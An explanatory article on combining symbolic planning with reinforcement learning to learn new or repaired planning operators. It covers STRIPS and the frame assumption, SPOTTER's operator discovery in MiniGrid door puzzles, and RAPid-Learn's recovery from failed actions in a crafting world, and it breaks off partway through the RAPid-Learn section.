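# Learning New Planning Operators by Reinforcement Learning When Symbolic Plans Fail

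## Planning operators, reinforcement learning and failed plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A symbolic planner works from a written model of the world, which lists the actions an agent can take, the conditions each requires and the results each has. People usually write these models by hand, and an error or gap in the model can leave the planner with a plan that does not work, or with no plan at all. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions without knowing their results in advance, receives numerical rewards, and gradually settles on behaviour that earns more reward.

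Symbolic planning and reinforcement learning have roughly complementary strengths. One symbolic model serves many different goals, but it is limited by what its author foresaw. Reinforcement learning can do without that foresight, but Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2021) observe in *SPOTTER* that it tends to require millions of episodes of experience and often yields behaviour that does not carry over to other tasks. Hybrid systems plan while the model is adequate, switch to trial and error where it fails, and then return the learned behaviour to the planner as a new or repaired action.

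Whether learning a repair is worthwhile depends partly on how much trial and error it takes. It also depends on whether the learned behaviour changes things that the planner's model treats as fixed, because later plans would then rest on false assumptions.

### Operators and the frame assumption

The usual way of describing actions to a planner goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed for a robot that would navigate and rearrange objects. They separated the routine that moves the robot from the operator, a symbolic description of that routine used for planning. An operator has a name, preconditions (what must hold before the action) and effects (what the action makes true or false). Preconditions and effects consist of fluents, true-or-false statements about the world that actions can change, such as "the door is locked".

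Sarathy and colleagues wrote a compact example for a grid world of two rooms with a locked door between them. Their operator *usekey* has three preconditions: the agent faces the door, the agent holds the key, and the door is locked. Its effects are that the door is open, not closed and not locked. To predict what follows when an operator $o$ runs in a fluent state $\sigma$ (a list of which fluents are true and which false), a STRIPS planner applies one rule:

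$$\sigma' = \mathrm{eff}(o)\ \cup\ \{\text{values in } \sigma \text{ of every fluent that } \mathrm{eff}(o) \text{ does not mention}\}$$

The new state is the effects plus everything else unchanged. For *usekey* that gives:

| Fluent | Before | After | Where the new value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| the door is locked | true | false | effect |
| the door is open | false | true | effect |
| the agent faces the door | true | true | carried over |
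| the agent holds the key | true | true | carried over |
| the ball is in the agent's room | true | true | carried over |

The frame assumption is the default that fluents an operator does not mention keep their values. It began as a way to save work. Cordell Green's earlier system treated planning as a single large proof and needed a special axiom for every relation that an action leaves unchanged. If a plan depended on the position of a box, the system might have to prove after each movement of the robot that the box was still there. Nilsson and Fikes removed the need for these proofs by adopting the convention that an operator lists what it changes and everything else stays the same.

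In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called this way of representing operators arguably their key technical contribution. They also called their solution to the problem of unaffected facts "vague and flawed", because a satisfactory formal account came only years later, from Vladimir Lifschitz. In *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a machine-checked proof of Lifschitz's 1987 theorem, an operator description is sound only if, in every state that satisfies its preconditions, the real action is possible and produces the listed effects. The action must also leave true every true fluent that the description does not delete, and leave false every false fluent that it does not add. If every operator is sound and the description of the starting state is correct, any plan the system accepts will run in the world and end in a state that matches the prediction, but a single unsound operator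 voids this guarantee.

So the frame assumption can be false. For example, if the key snaps off in the lock as the door opens, every listed effect of *usekey* has occurred, but the planner's state still has the agent holding a key.

The designer vouches for the claim when an action is hand-written, since the same people usually write both the operator and the routine behind it and can compare the two. Sarathy and colleagues accept the frame assumption for all their initial operators with one exception. An object set down in the wrong place may block a door, so they leave that fluent undetermined when the agent puts something down.

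Yolanda Gil, who built a system called EXPO that corrects faulty planning models, writes in *Learning by Experimentation* (Gil, 1994) that people who define operators often forget unusual preconditions or side effects. (A side effect is a change that is neither the purpose of a behaviour nor on its operator's list of effects.) In one of her examples, the operator for putting one object down next to another lacks the effect that the robot no longer holds the object. The action always succeeds, but the planner's state is wrong from then on, and the error surfaces only when a later step depends on what the robot is holding.

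Some changes are hard to list, even for a careful author. If the robot pushes one of two adjacent boxes away, "next to" becomes false only because the box has moved. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with this by linking each derived fact to the basic facts it depends on, so that deleting a box's old position also deletes the facts derived from it.

### Reinforcement learning and options

Reinforcement learning works with raw states and low-level actions, below the level of fluents. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of low-level actions $A$, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r$ after each action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the grid world, a state specifies the agent's exact cell and heading and the cell of every object, and the actions include "turn left"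 and "forward". Each action taken counts as one environment step, the basic unit of experience. An episode is one run from a starting state until success, failure or a step limit.

The agent learns a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks an action in each state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define the value of a state under a policy as the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on:

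$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big(r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s\big)$$

Discounting makes a late reward count for less. If the only reward is 1 for success and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a behaviour that always succeeds on its twentieth step has a value of $0.99^{19}$ at the start, or about 0.83, while one that always succeeds on its fifth step has a value of about 0.96. With this kind of reward, value depends on both how reliably and how quickly a policy reaches its target.

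It is often more convenient to attach values to actions. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the discounted reward to expect from taking $a$ in $s$ and choosing the best action at every step afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Q-learning estimates these values without knowing $p$. The agent keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action, and after each step it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, towards what has just happened:

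$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\big)$$

To keep exploring, the agent commonly follows an $\epsilon$-greedy rule, in which it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

This can be slow. If all estimates start at zero, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first success raises the estimate for the final action to 0.1. The next time the agent follows the same path, the estimate for the preceding action rises to 0.0099, and further successes gradually spread information about the reward to earlier states. Until the first success, every estimate is zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing between actions. It therefore learns to reach a target a few steps away much faster than one at the end of a long task, and hybrid systems exploit this by letting the planner cover most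 of the distance.

A planner needs actions that last longer than a single step. Sutton and colleagues represent these actions as options. An option has an initiation set $I$, the states in which it may start; a policy $\pi$, which picks the low-level actions while it runs; and a termination condition $\beta$, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, an option for opening a door may start wherever a door is present. Its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and the option stops when the door is open.

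### The integrated planning task

The two levels now need connecting. Sarathy and colleagues do this with what they call an integrated planning task, and Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, adopt the same scheme with small changes. It has four parts, written $\langle T, M, d, e\rangle$:

- $T$ is the planner's problem: the fluents, the operators, the initial fluent state and the goal.
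- $M$ is the environment, a Markov decision process.
- $d$ is the detector, a function that turns a raw state into the fluents the planner works with.
- $e$ assigns to each operator an executor, the controller that carries it out.

An executor is an option with one addition. Its policy and its stopping rule may depend on the state $s_{init}$ in which it began, as well as on the current state. The reason lies in the frame assumption. For an executor to match its operator exactly, it has to stop when, and only when, the effects hold and every fluent that the operator leaves unchanged has its original value:

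$$\beta(s_{init}, s) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ d(s) \supseteq \mathrm{eff}(o) \cup \{\text{values in } d(s_{init}) \text{ of the fluents } o \text{ leaves unchanged}\}$$

and 0 otherwise. The current state alone cannot settle this. It may show that a door is blocked, but not whether the door was already blocked when the action began. An ordinary option keeps no record of its starting point, so it cannot enforce the frame assumption. (SPOTTER sidesteps the difficulty by treating whatever its learned operators do not mention as unknown.) The condition is also silent about what happens on the way. An executor may put the key down and pick it up again, provided the fluents are back at their old values when it stops.

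The detector makes planning manageable by discarding detail. The planning model for the grid world includes moves such as "go to the key", but not coordinates or the low-level actions for stepping forward and turning. When a ball moves from one open cell to another, the raw state changes, but the fluents may not. If no fluent changes, the planner's state does not record the ball's move, even if it matters later.

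Sarathy and colleagues call a task solvable if some executor can reach the goal from every starting state, and plannable if sequences of the agent's existing operators can do so. The interesting tasks are solvable but not plannable, meaning that the agent is physically capable of the task but its existing operators are not enough to form a plan.

### From failed plan to recorded behaviour

In their example of such a task, a ball lies directly in front of the locked door. The agent has operators for going to objects, picking them up, putting them down and using the key. Because the model contains no cells, no combination of these operators reliably moves the ball out of the way.

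A hybrid agent first passes the raw state through the detector and searches for a plan. If it finds one, it runs the executors in order and consults the detector between them. This kind of checking dates back to STRIPS. Fikes and Nilsson recall that when their robot, Shakey, executed a plan, the resulting state often differed from the expected one. For each step, they computed the statements that had to be true for the rest of the plan to work and checked only those, since most facts about a situation don't affect whether the plan succeeds.

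The agent reaches an impasse when the search finds no plan, or when an action in the plan does not have its expected effects. It then learns by acting directly in the environment with low-level actions, and it earns a reward for reaching a plannable state, meaning one from which the planner can reach the goal with its existing operators. The agent therefore does not have to learn the whole task. In the blocked-door puzzle, it only has to move the ball aside, after which control returns to the planner, which can plan to go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key.

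Once the policy is learned, a system can store it as the executor of a new operator with preconditions and effects, or attach it to an existing operator as a substitute for the routine that failed. In either case, the agent can reuse the behaviour without learning it again.

In the blocked-door puzzle, an operator is missing, and the problem appears before the agent moves. Goel and colleagues study the other kind of impasse, in which a plan fails during execution. Their agent, in a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, has a plan that depends on breaking trees for wood. The environment then changes so that a tree breaks only if the agent is holding an axe. The planner still produces its old plan, and the agent strikes the tree, but the expected log does not appear. A change that the agent's model does not describe is called a novelty. In *Towards building Autonomous AI Agents and Robots for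 Open World Environments*, Goel (2024) stresses that novelty is relative to the agent. For example, a space telescope is new to a layman but routine for the astronomer who works with it.

Gil worked out in more detail which faults in a model lead to which symptoms. Some problems have no solution when an operator is missing, or when an operator lacks the effect the planner would have chosen it for. A missing precondition causes execution to fail only some of the time. For example, if the operator for opening doors omits the requirement that the door be unlocked, it fails only when the door is locked.

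A missing side effect produces neither symptom directly. The action has the effect the plan needed, but the planner's state is wrong about something else. Gil notes that the error can be harmless or even convenient, as when an action has already achieved a later goal and the agent can skip a step. At other times the agent has to repair its plan. The error is not immediately apparent, since checking every known fact after every action is, in her judgement, highly impractical in real domains.

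The hybrid systems also check only part of the state. After each action, the algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues tests whether the next operator's preconditions hold, and the algorithm of Goel and colleagues tests whether the last operator's known effects hold. Neither test detects a false frame assumption until a later step depends on the fluent that was wrongly assumed to be unchanged.

### Learning a controller, or the operator as well

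When an operator fails in execution, its effects still define success, so the system can reward the learner whenever the detector reports them, and only the policy is unknown. Much earlier work addresses this case. Matthew Grounds and Daniel Kudenko's PLANQ of 2005, for example, combined STRIPS planning with Q-learning so that the agent would converge faster on a good policy. Sarathy and colleagues point out that these methods require a plan, or at least a task for which one exists.

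Other researchers worked on the symbolic side and assumed that the controllers already existed. Gil's *Learning New Planning Operators by Exploration and Experimentation* (1993) proposed acquiring missing operators by analogy with known ones and by splitting large operators into meaningful parts. Her 1994 work refined operators by experiment but learned no controllers for them. In 2018, George Konidaris and colleagues instead started with an agent that already had its high-level behaviours and derived the symbols and operators to describe them.

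When both the operator and a controller for it are missing, the system must decide what the new action should achieve, find a policy that achieves it, and determine from which situations the policy works. It must also identify which fluents the action leaves unchanged, with no designer to guarantee this. A reward for reaching a plannable state gives the learner no incentive to preserve a fluent that the rest of the plan does not need.

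## SPOTTER: inventing an operator when no plan exists

In the blocked-door puzzle, the agent has neither an operator for moving the ball aside nor a controller that does it. Sarathy and colleagues built SPOTTER (Synthesizing Planning Operators through Targeted Exploration and Reinforcement) for this case. In their formulation, an agent given an integrated planning task that is solvable but not plannable must construct new operators, each with an executor, that make the task plannable. Nobody shows the agent a successful plan or tells it which operator it lacks.

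### Why the planner is stuck

The puzzle runs in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees and LLMs* (2026) lists MiniGrid's low-level actions as left, right, forward, pickup, drop, toggle and done. According to *Rank the Episodes* (2021), the agent can carry only one object at a time and needs a key to open a locked door.

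A person would pick up the ball, drop it somewhere else and fetch the key. The planner can't do the same, even though the agent's model contains operators for picking things up and putting them down. In the planning model in Sarathy and colleagues' supplement, the agent must face the door to use the key, and the operators that take it to a door require that the door not be blocked. But no operator has "the door is not blocked" among its effects.

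The operator *pickup* does not mention blocked doors, so under the frame assumption the planner treats the door as still blocked after the agent has lifted the ball from in front of it. Correcting that entry would still not produce a plan, because the agent has to put the ball down before it can take the key, and *putdown* is the one operator whose effect on blocked doors the designers left undetermined. In the model, "the door is blocked" can therefore go from true to unknown but never to false, and the planner does not accept an unknown precondition as satisfied. The agent has to learn, at the level of cells and headings, a way of putting the ball down that reliably leaves the door clear.

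### Exploring until a plan appears

SPOTTER begins each episode with a breadth-first search through the fluent states that the existing operators can produce, and it stores every state it visits in a set called $\Sigma_{reach}$. The set matters later because a new operator is useful only if the planner can get the agent to a state where the operator can start.

When the search finds no plan, the agent starts taking low-level actions under an $\epsilon$-greedy policy. The policy's learner receives a reward of 1 for reaching any plannable state, so the agent acts at random until it first reaches one. After each step, the detector identifies the current fluents, and SPOTTER checks whether they match a situation it has already found to be plannable. If they do not, it runs the planner again from the new state. These repeated searches use computation but no environment steps.

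Eventually the agent happens to pick up the ball and drop it away from the door. From that state, the planner finds a four-step plan for fetching the key and opening the door. The agent stops exploring and carries out the plan. It can therefore complete the task and collect the reward before it has learned anything reusable.

### Working backwards from the goal

The agent now has an example of a plannable state, but that state is a poor target for learning because it assigns a value to every fluent in the model, and most of them are irrelevant to the plan. A policy trained to recreate the whole state would be solving a much harder problem than necessary.

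SPOTTER reduces the state to what the plan needs by goal regression, a standard technique from backward planning. It starts with the goal and works through the plan from the last operator to the first. At each operator $o$ it removes the conditions that $o$ brings about and adds the conditions that $o$ requires:

$$\delta^{-1}(\tilde\sigma, o) = \mathrm{pre}(o) \cup \big(\tilde\sigma \setminus \mathrm{eff}(o)\big)$$

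Here $\tilde\sigma$ is a partial fluent state, which gives values to some fluents and leaves the rest open. The result is the smallest set of conditions from which the remaining steps lead to the goal. Starting from the goal "the door is open", the operators in the supplement give the following:

| Operator | What must hold before it for the rest of the plan to work |
|---|---|
| use the key | agent faces the door; agent holds the key; door is locked |
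| go to the door | agent holds the key; door is locked; door is not blocked; agent is in the same room as the door; nothing is directly in front of the agent |
| pick up the key | agent faces the key; hands are free; agent does not hold the key; door is locked; door is not blocked; agent is in the same room as the door |
| go to the key | agent faces the ball; hands are free; agent does not hold the key; door is locked; door is not blocked; agent is in the same room as the door and the key |

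The bottom row contains the same seven fluents that Sarathy and colleagues report as the subgoal for this puzzle. Six of them make obvious sense. The seventh, that the agent face the ball, is an accident of how the agent reached the state. It had just dropped the ball and was still facing it, so the planner used the model's separate version of "go to" for an agent with an object in front of it. Regression then added that version's precondition to the subgoal. If the agent had first turned towards an empty cell, the same procedure would have required that nothing be directly in front of it.

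Each row is a candidate for the effects of a new operator, since an action that achieved it would let the planner reach the goal. The bottom row leaves the most work to the planner, because the learned behaviour has to clear the door but not fetch or carry the key.

### One learner for each candidate

SPOTTER creates a separate Q-learner for every candidate. Each learner receives a reward of 1 when the current fluents include all of its candidate's conditions and 0 otherwise. Every step the exploring agent takes updates the tables of all the learners, which do not choose actions themselves during exploration. Q-learning allows this because its update uses the best available next action, whichever action the agent chooses next.

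The learners persist across episodes. If the agent later reaches a plannable state that no existing candidate covers, for example because it is facing a different object, SPOTTER regresses the goal through the new plan and adds learners for the results.

When a learner is good enough, SPOTTER turns it into an executor. In each state, the executor takes the action with the highest estimated value, and it stops as soon as all the candidate's conditions hold.

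### Generalising the preconditions

The new behaviour also needs preconditions, which define when the planner may use it. SPOTTER's GEN-PRECON procedure derives them from the learner's value estimates. It averages the values of all the raw states that match a set of fluents, and accepts the set as preconditions if the average is above a threshold $\tau$, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

1. GEN-PRECON takes the fluent states in $\Sigma_{reach}$ and keeps those whose value is above the threshold. Each is already a usable set of preconditions, though a very specific one.
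2. It compares each of them with every fluent state the learner has visited and keeps only the fluents on which the two agree.
3. If the shorter list still has an average value above the threshold, GEN-PRECON accepts it as a further set of preconditions and puts it in the queue for more shortening.

Suppose the policy does well when the agent starts facing the key, and the learner has also visited a state that differs only in that the agent faces a wall. Keeping only the conditions the two descriptions share gives a shorter list that covers both cases. This list still excludes an agent that faces the ball, because "the agent faces the ball" is false in both descriptions. SPOTTER accepts the shorter list only if the average over all matching raw states stays above 0.9. The search can stop at any point and return its results so far. More time gives shorter, more general lists.

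The threshold also limits how long a learned behaviour can be. The discount factor in the experiments was 0.99, and the learner earns its reward on arrival. A policy that always arrives on its eleventh step therefore has a value of $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904, while one that always arrives on its twelfth has a value of about 0.895. A policy that takes twelve or more steps would never qualify, even if it always succeeded. This may not matter in a small room, but a larger world would need a lower threshold or a discount factor closer to 1.

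Because SPOTTER checks the average value of the matching states, it can also accept preconditions that allow states where the policy does badly. If nine matching states have a value of 0.99 and a tenth has a value of 0.2, the average is 0.911 and SPOTTER accepts the preconditions. Sarathy and colleagues assume that the executor of a hand-written operator works wherever the preconditions hold, but for learned operators they define "consistently achieves" as an average above the threshold, which is a weaker standard.

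### The fluents that an operator leaves unchanged

A new operator now has effects and preconditions. What remains is everything its effects do not mention. An ordinary STRIPS operator would carry all of those fluents over unchanged. SPOTTER uses what Sarathy and colleagues call open-world operators, which have three parts: preconditions, effects, and a set $\mathrm{static}(o)$ of fluents known not to change. The planner predicts the result of an operator like this:

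$$\delta(\tilde\sigma, o) = \mathrm{eff}(o)\ \cup\ \{\text{values in } \tilde\sigma \text{ of the fluents in } \mathrm{static}(o)\}$$

A fluent that is neither an effect nor in the static set becomes unknown after the operator runs. For most of the hand-written operators, the static set contains every fluent outside the effects, so they behave like ordinary STRIPS operators. SPOTTER leaves the static set empty for every learned operator, so the planner's predicted state after running one contains only its effects.

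Sarathy and colleagues give learned operators no static fluents so that an ordinary option is enough to execute them. An executor that must preserve fluents depends on its starting state, and its policy may too. For example, whether the agent should leave a door open or shut depends on whether it was open at the start. A Q-table normally has an entry for each state and action. If it also had to account for the starting state, it could need entries for every pair of starting and current states, and so far more experience to fill. Sarathy and colleagues leave learned operators with static fluents to future work.

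The drawback is that the planner discards information even about things the policy would never have affected. Suppose the room had a second door, already open, and the goal were to have both doors open. The agent would have to clear the blocked door before opening it, and after the learned operator the planner would no longer have a value for "the second door is open". No operator could restore that value, because *usekey* requires a door known to be locked and *opendoor* requires one known to be closed. The planner would find no plan, although the existing policy would move the ball without affecting the second door.

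SPOTTER could recover from this only by learning again. It would explore until the ball was out of the way. The detector would then report that the second door was open, and the planner would find a plan. Regression would add "the second door is open" to the target, and a new learner would start learning nearly the same behaviour.

In exchange, a learned operator cannot be wrong about a fluent it does not list. If the planner wrongly assumes that an unlisted fluent stays unchanged, its plan can fail during execution. Treating the fluent as unknown can only stop the planner from finding a plan that would have worked.

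### The discovered operator

The supplement includes one operator that SPOTTER discovered. It has 145 preconditions, 39 positive and 106 negative. Nearly all describe the agent's surroundings. They specify which of 64 numbered objects, presumably wall and floor tiles, are in the agent's room, and they require the agent to be facing one called obj0015. The preconditions that a person would recognise as relevant are that the door is locked, that the agent holds the key, and that the key, the ball and the door are in the agent's room.

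The preconditions omit "the door is blocked", even though the operator exists to deal with a blocked door. It is the only fluent in the effects that has no value in the preconditions. GEN-PRECON may have dropped it while shortening a longer list, or the list may describe a state that the planner reached through *putdown*, which makes this fluent unknown. Either way, the planner can use the operator whether or not anything is in front of the door.

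The operator adds five fluents and deletes two. It adds that the agent faces the ball, that its hands are free, that it is in the same room as the key and as the door, and that the door is locked. It deletes that the agent holds the key and that the door is blocked. These are exactly the seven conditions from the regression. A few examples show what the planner can predict after running it:

| Fluent | Before | After | Reason |
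|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's hands are free | false | true | effect |
| the agent holds the key | true | false | effect |
| the door is blocked | not specified | false | effect |
| the door is locked | true | true | effect |
| the door is open | false | unknown | not mentioned |
| the ball is in the agent's room | true | unknown | not mentioned |
| the agent faces obj0015 | true | unknown | not mentioned |

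SPOTTER took the effects from what the rest of the plan needs, without examining what the policy changes, so the list includes fluents that were already true. Moving the ball does not lock the door, but *usekey* applies only if the door is locked, so the operator has to guarantee that it is. Three of the seven effects repeat preconditions like this. They serve the same purpose as a static set would have, but only for the fluents this plan depends on.

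The list also omits real changes. An agent that ends up facing the ball is no longer facing obj0015, so that fluent changes every time the operator succeeds, but the planner treats it as unknown. The planner also treats the door as locked without determining whether it is open, because no rule in the model connects the two. A later paper from the same group, *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025), instead takes an operator's effects from the fluents observed to differ before and after a transition.

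The operator's preconditions lead to roundabout plans. The agent would have to pick up the key and walk to obj0015 before starting the learned behaviour. Since it can carry only one object, it would then have to drop the key to move the ball, and go back for the key afterwards. The operator is correct and its plan reaches the goal, but the procedure does not favour starting points that avoid wasted effort.

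### Results on three puzzles

Sarathy and colleagues tested SPOTTER on three puzzles in sequence. Each puzzle has two rooms with a locked door between them, and the agent and the key start at random positions in the left room.

| Puzzle | Obstacle | Goal | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | open the door | 10,000 |
| 2 | a ball directly in front of the door | open the door | 20,000 |
| 3 | a ball directly in front of the door | reach a green square in the far corner of the other room | 10,000 |

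In each of ten runs of the whole sequence, SPOTTER kept the operators it had learned in puzzle 2 when it moved on to puzzle 3. The learning rate was 0.1, and the share of random actions fell from 90% towards 5% during each puzzle. Faster solutions earned more reward. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives MiniGrid's standard reward for success as $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken} / \text{maximum steps})$, so an agent that uses half the allowed steps earns 0.55.

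The paper compares SPOTTER with three versions of tabular Q-learning. The first used only low-level actions. The second could also choose the hand-written executors, such as "go to the key", as single actions. The third had the same choices and also used what it learned about the executors to update its estimates for the low-level actions inside them.

SPOTTER earned more reward than each of the three baselines within the allotted episodes and improved faster. The baselines converged only at around 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes, at least twenty times the 40,000 that SPOTTER had for all three puzzles together. SPOTTER had part of this advantage from the start. In puzzle 1, its planner can produce a working plan from almost every starting position, so it has almost nothing to learn, while the baselines have to discover the whole sequence of actions. Two of the baselines had the same executors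 as SPOTTER but not the operators that describe when each executor applies and what it achieves. The gap therefore mainly reflects the benefit of having a nearly complete symbolic model.

When Sarathy and colleagues ran the baselines for 2,000,000 episodes, the baselines eventually overtook SPOTTER and earned higher rewards. The hand-written executors work but are not optimised for speed, and some tasks have shorter solutions if the agent does not divide them into subgoals. An agent that learns the entire task from low-level actions can find those shortcuts, while SPOTTER follows its plan. On these results, plain Q-learning would be the better choice for an agent that will repeat one fixed task millions of times.

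Puzzle 3 is the best evidence that learning an operator is worthwhile. The goal had changed, but SPOTTER's performance did not drop, and the agent never entered its learning procedure or generated new preconditions. The planner used the operator from puzzle 2 in a plan for a goal that had played no part in learning it. The operator's seven guaranteed fluents and the effects of the hand-written operators that followed it were evidently enough for the new plan.

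This test was favourable to SPOTTER, however. The rooms, the door and the ball's starting position were unchanged, and the researchers had arranged the puzzles by hand so that the second would produce an operator useful in the third. They did not compare SPOTTER with methods for transfer or curriculum learning because, they argued, those do not handle cases where the agent must learn new representations. They also left out deep reinforcement learning because SPOTTER uses no neural networks.

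### What more exploration adds

SPOTTER normally adds an operator to the planner's model as soon as the operator's value passes the threshold. In a separate experiment on puzzle 2, Sarathy and colleagues let it keep learning for 50,000 episodes and recorded the new operators every 50 episodes. They did not count operators whose preconditions were a more specific version of a set already found.

A single learner produced 9,049 operators by episode 29,500 and none after that. They all had the same effects and underlying policy and differed only in their preconditions. Once the first usable set of preconditions appeared, shorter sets followed quickly as more states' values passed the threshold. Progress stalled shortly after episode 10,000 because further generalisation would have covered states that the agent had rarely visited and whose values were still low. New operators had more preconditions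 again for a while, and then a second wave of generalisation went further than the first.

Most of the early operators were redundant. Sarathy and colleagues say that one operator dominates another if its preconditions are a strict subset of the other's, which means it applies everywhere the other does and in more situations. By episode 30,000, almost all of the operators were dominated by others, and nearly all the exceptions came from the last few thousand episodes. They conclude that waiting longer before adding operators to the model would give strictly better ones.

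SPOTTER's main loop works against this because it ends as soon as the agent completes one episode without having to learn. By then, the model may contain only early operators with long lists of preconditions. One successful episode also doesn't show that the task is plannable, which by definition requires a plan from every possible starting state. Since the agent and the key start at random positions, a later episode could begin in a state the new operators do not cover.

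### Limits of the method

SPOTTER stores a separate value for every state and action, and GEN-PRECON averages over all the states that match a description. Neither is feasible when states are camera images or joint angles. Sarathy and colleagues expect a version with deep reinforcement learning to need a different way to generate preconditions. In *Speeding-up Continual Learning through Information Gains in Novel Experiences*, Lorang, Goel and colleagues describe SPOTTER as the group's tabular approach and note that its successor learns with a neural network.

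The three puzzles are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the agent's grip sometimes slipped, an operator could no longer guarantee its effects. Sarathy and colleagues think SPOTTER could be used when outcomes are random, but say it would need a more robust measure of confidence in an operator than an average value.

The most serious restriction is that a learned operator may not work when the layout changes. The policy is a table indexed by exact states, including the positions of the agent and the objects. Sarathy and colleagues point out that an operator from puzzle 2 would be useless in puzzle 3 if the door had moved up or down by a single cell. The agent would have no experience of the resulting states, so its choice of action in them would be arbitrary. Yet the planner could still include the operator in a plan, because its preconditions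 contain no coordinates. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that agents should ideally learn short programs, which could work regardless of the layout.

Goel and colleagues, who include four of SPOTTER's five authors, later gave further reasons for changing the design, objecting that it assumes a fixed starting configuration, needs its own planner, and explores without using what the agent already knows about its domain. The first objection does not hold for the agent and the key, whose positions varied in the experiments, but it does hold for the door. Unguided exploration affects every new impasse, because the agent can only move randomly until it first happens to reach a state from which it can plan.

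## RAPid-Learn: replacing an action that fails during execution

RAPid-Learn, short for "Learning to Recover and Plan Again", handles cases where the planner produces a complete plan but one of its actions no longer works, whereas SPOTTER starts learning when the planner finds no plan. Goel and colleagues' agent plans with a standard planner, uses a neural network to learn a substitute for the failed action, and uses its planning model to decide what to try first.

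### The crafting world

The experiments use a 12-by-12 grid with an outer wall, trees and a crafting table. *NovelGridworlds* (Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of world to test how agents detect and adapt to sudden changes.

The agent's goal is to make a pogo stick. It breaks trees for logs, cuts each log into four planks, and turns every two planks into four sticks. At the crafting table, it combines planks and sticks into a tree tap, a tool for drawing rubber from a tree. With enough planks, sticks and rubber, it can make the pogo stick at the same table. Wood is limited, so an agent that wastes it may not have enough left to make the pogo stick.

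The recipes involve quantities, so the planning model includes item counts as well as true-or-false fluents. For example, the operator *break* requires the agent to face a tree. It gives the agent one more log, removes one tree from the world, and leaves the agent facing empty air. The planner, MetricFF, can handle these quantities.

The learner works from sensor readings. Beams in eight directions locate the closest object of each kind, and other sensors report what the agent carries and which item it has selected. These readings contain no coordinates, so a learned policy is less tied to one layout than SPOTTER's table of exact states is. The agent can turn, step forward, break and craft things, and call ready-made routines such as "approach tree" as single actions.

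### From a failed action to a learning problem

When an operator runs without producing its known effects, the agent checks whether it has already learned an executor for that operator. If not, it learns one and stores it. It then runs the executor.

The agent learns in episodes of at most 300 steps. At the start of each episode, it makes a plan from the initial configuration of the world and executes it up to the failed operator. It starts exploring only at that point, so all the practice happens where the plan failed. The procedure assumes that the world can be reset for every episode, and the agent may run up to 100,000 episodes.

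Since only a failure triggers learning, the agent overlooks changes that would help it. In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) added a chest with every ingredient for the pogo stick to a similar world. The RAPid-Learn agent did not adapt to the chest, because its original plan still worked.

### Which end states count as success

In RAPid-Learn, the learner's goal is to reach a state that satisfies the effects of either the failed operator or later operators in the plan that depend on it. If *break* has stopped working, for example, any state in which the agent has gained a log counts, however it got the log.

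One test scenario needs this second option. Breaking trees no longer has any effect, but a new action, *scrape-plank*, yields four planks directly from a tree. No behaviour can produce a log, so an agent rewarded only for logs would never succeed. But the plan used the log to make planks, and the effect of *craft plank* is four planks, so an agent that scrapes planks from a tree reaches an acceptable state without a log.

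For a failed operator $o$, write $\hat o$ for the later operators in the plan whose preconditions include the effects of $o$. The learned executor stops under this condition:

$$\beta(s_{init}, s) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \big(d(s) \supseteq \mathrm{eff}(o)\ \text{ or }\ d(s) \supseteq \mathrm{eff}(\hat o)\big)\ \text{ and a plan from } d(s) \text{ to the goal exists}$$

Sarathy and colleagues' definition of the integrated planning task also required an executor to restore every fluent that its operator leaves unchanged. RAPid-Learn omits this requirement. The starting state $s_{init}$ is still an argument of $\beta$, but the right-hand side doesn't use it. A learned executor may change any other fluent, provided the planner can still find a plan that reaches the goal.

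### The reward

The reward follows the same logic. Let $S_r$ be the set of acceptable states. After each step the agent receives

$$r = \begin{cases} +1000 & \text{if the new state is in } S_r \text{ and a plan to the goal exists} \\ -350 & \text{if the new state is in } S_r \text{ and no plan to the goal exists} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the second case, the episode ends when the agent has obtained what it was after but has done something irreversible on the way, such as using up wood that the rest of the plan needs.

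An agent that succeeds on its twentieth step collects $1000 - 19 = 981$ in total, while one that reaches a dead end on that step collects $-350 - 19 = -369$. An agent that wanders for all 300 steps collects $-300$. Ignoring discounting, an agent therefore does better by achieving nothing than by reaching its target in a way that ruins the plan.

The policy is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 24 units. A policy-gradient method trains it by making actions that led to high total reward more probable. Training stops once about 96 of the last 100 episodes have succeeded with an average reward of at least 900. Even an agent that never failed would have to finish within about 100 steps on average to reach that average reward.

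### Exploring with what the agent already knows

SPOTTER explores at random until its first success. Goel and colleagues shorten this search by assuming that whatever is new in the world is the reason the agent is stuck. The agent has a list of the new objects and actions from the start, but it has to learn what they do.

Some episodes begin next to a new object, so that exploration starts from a promising place. The agent picks the object at random, and the planner produces a plan for reaching it. The probability of starting an episode this way falls from 30% to 5% during training.

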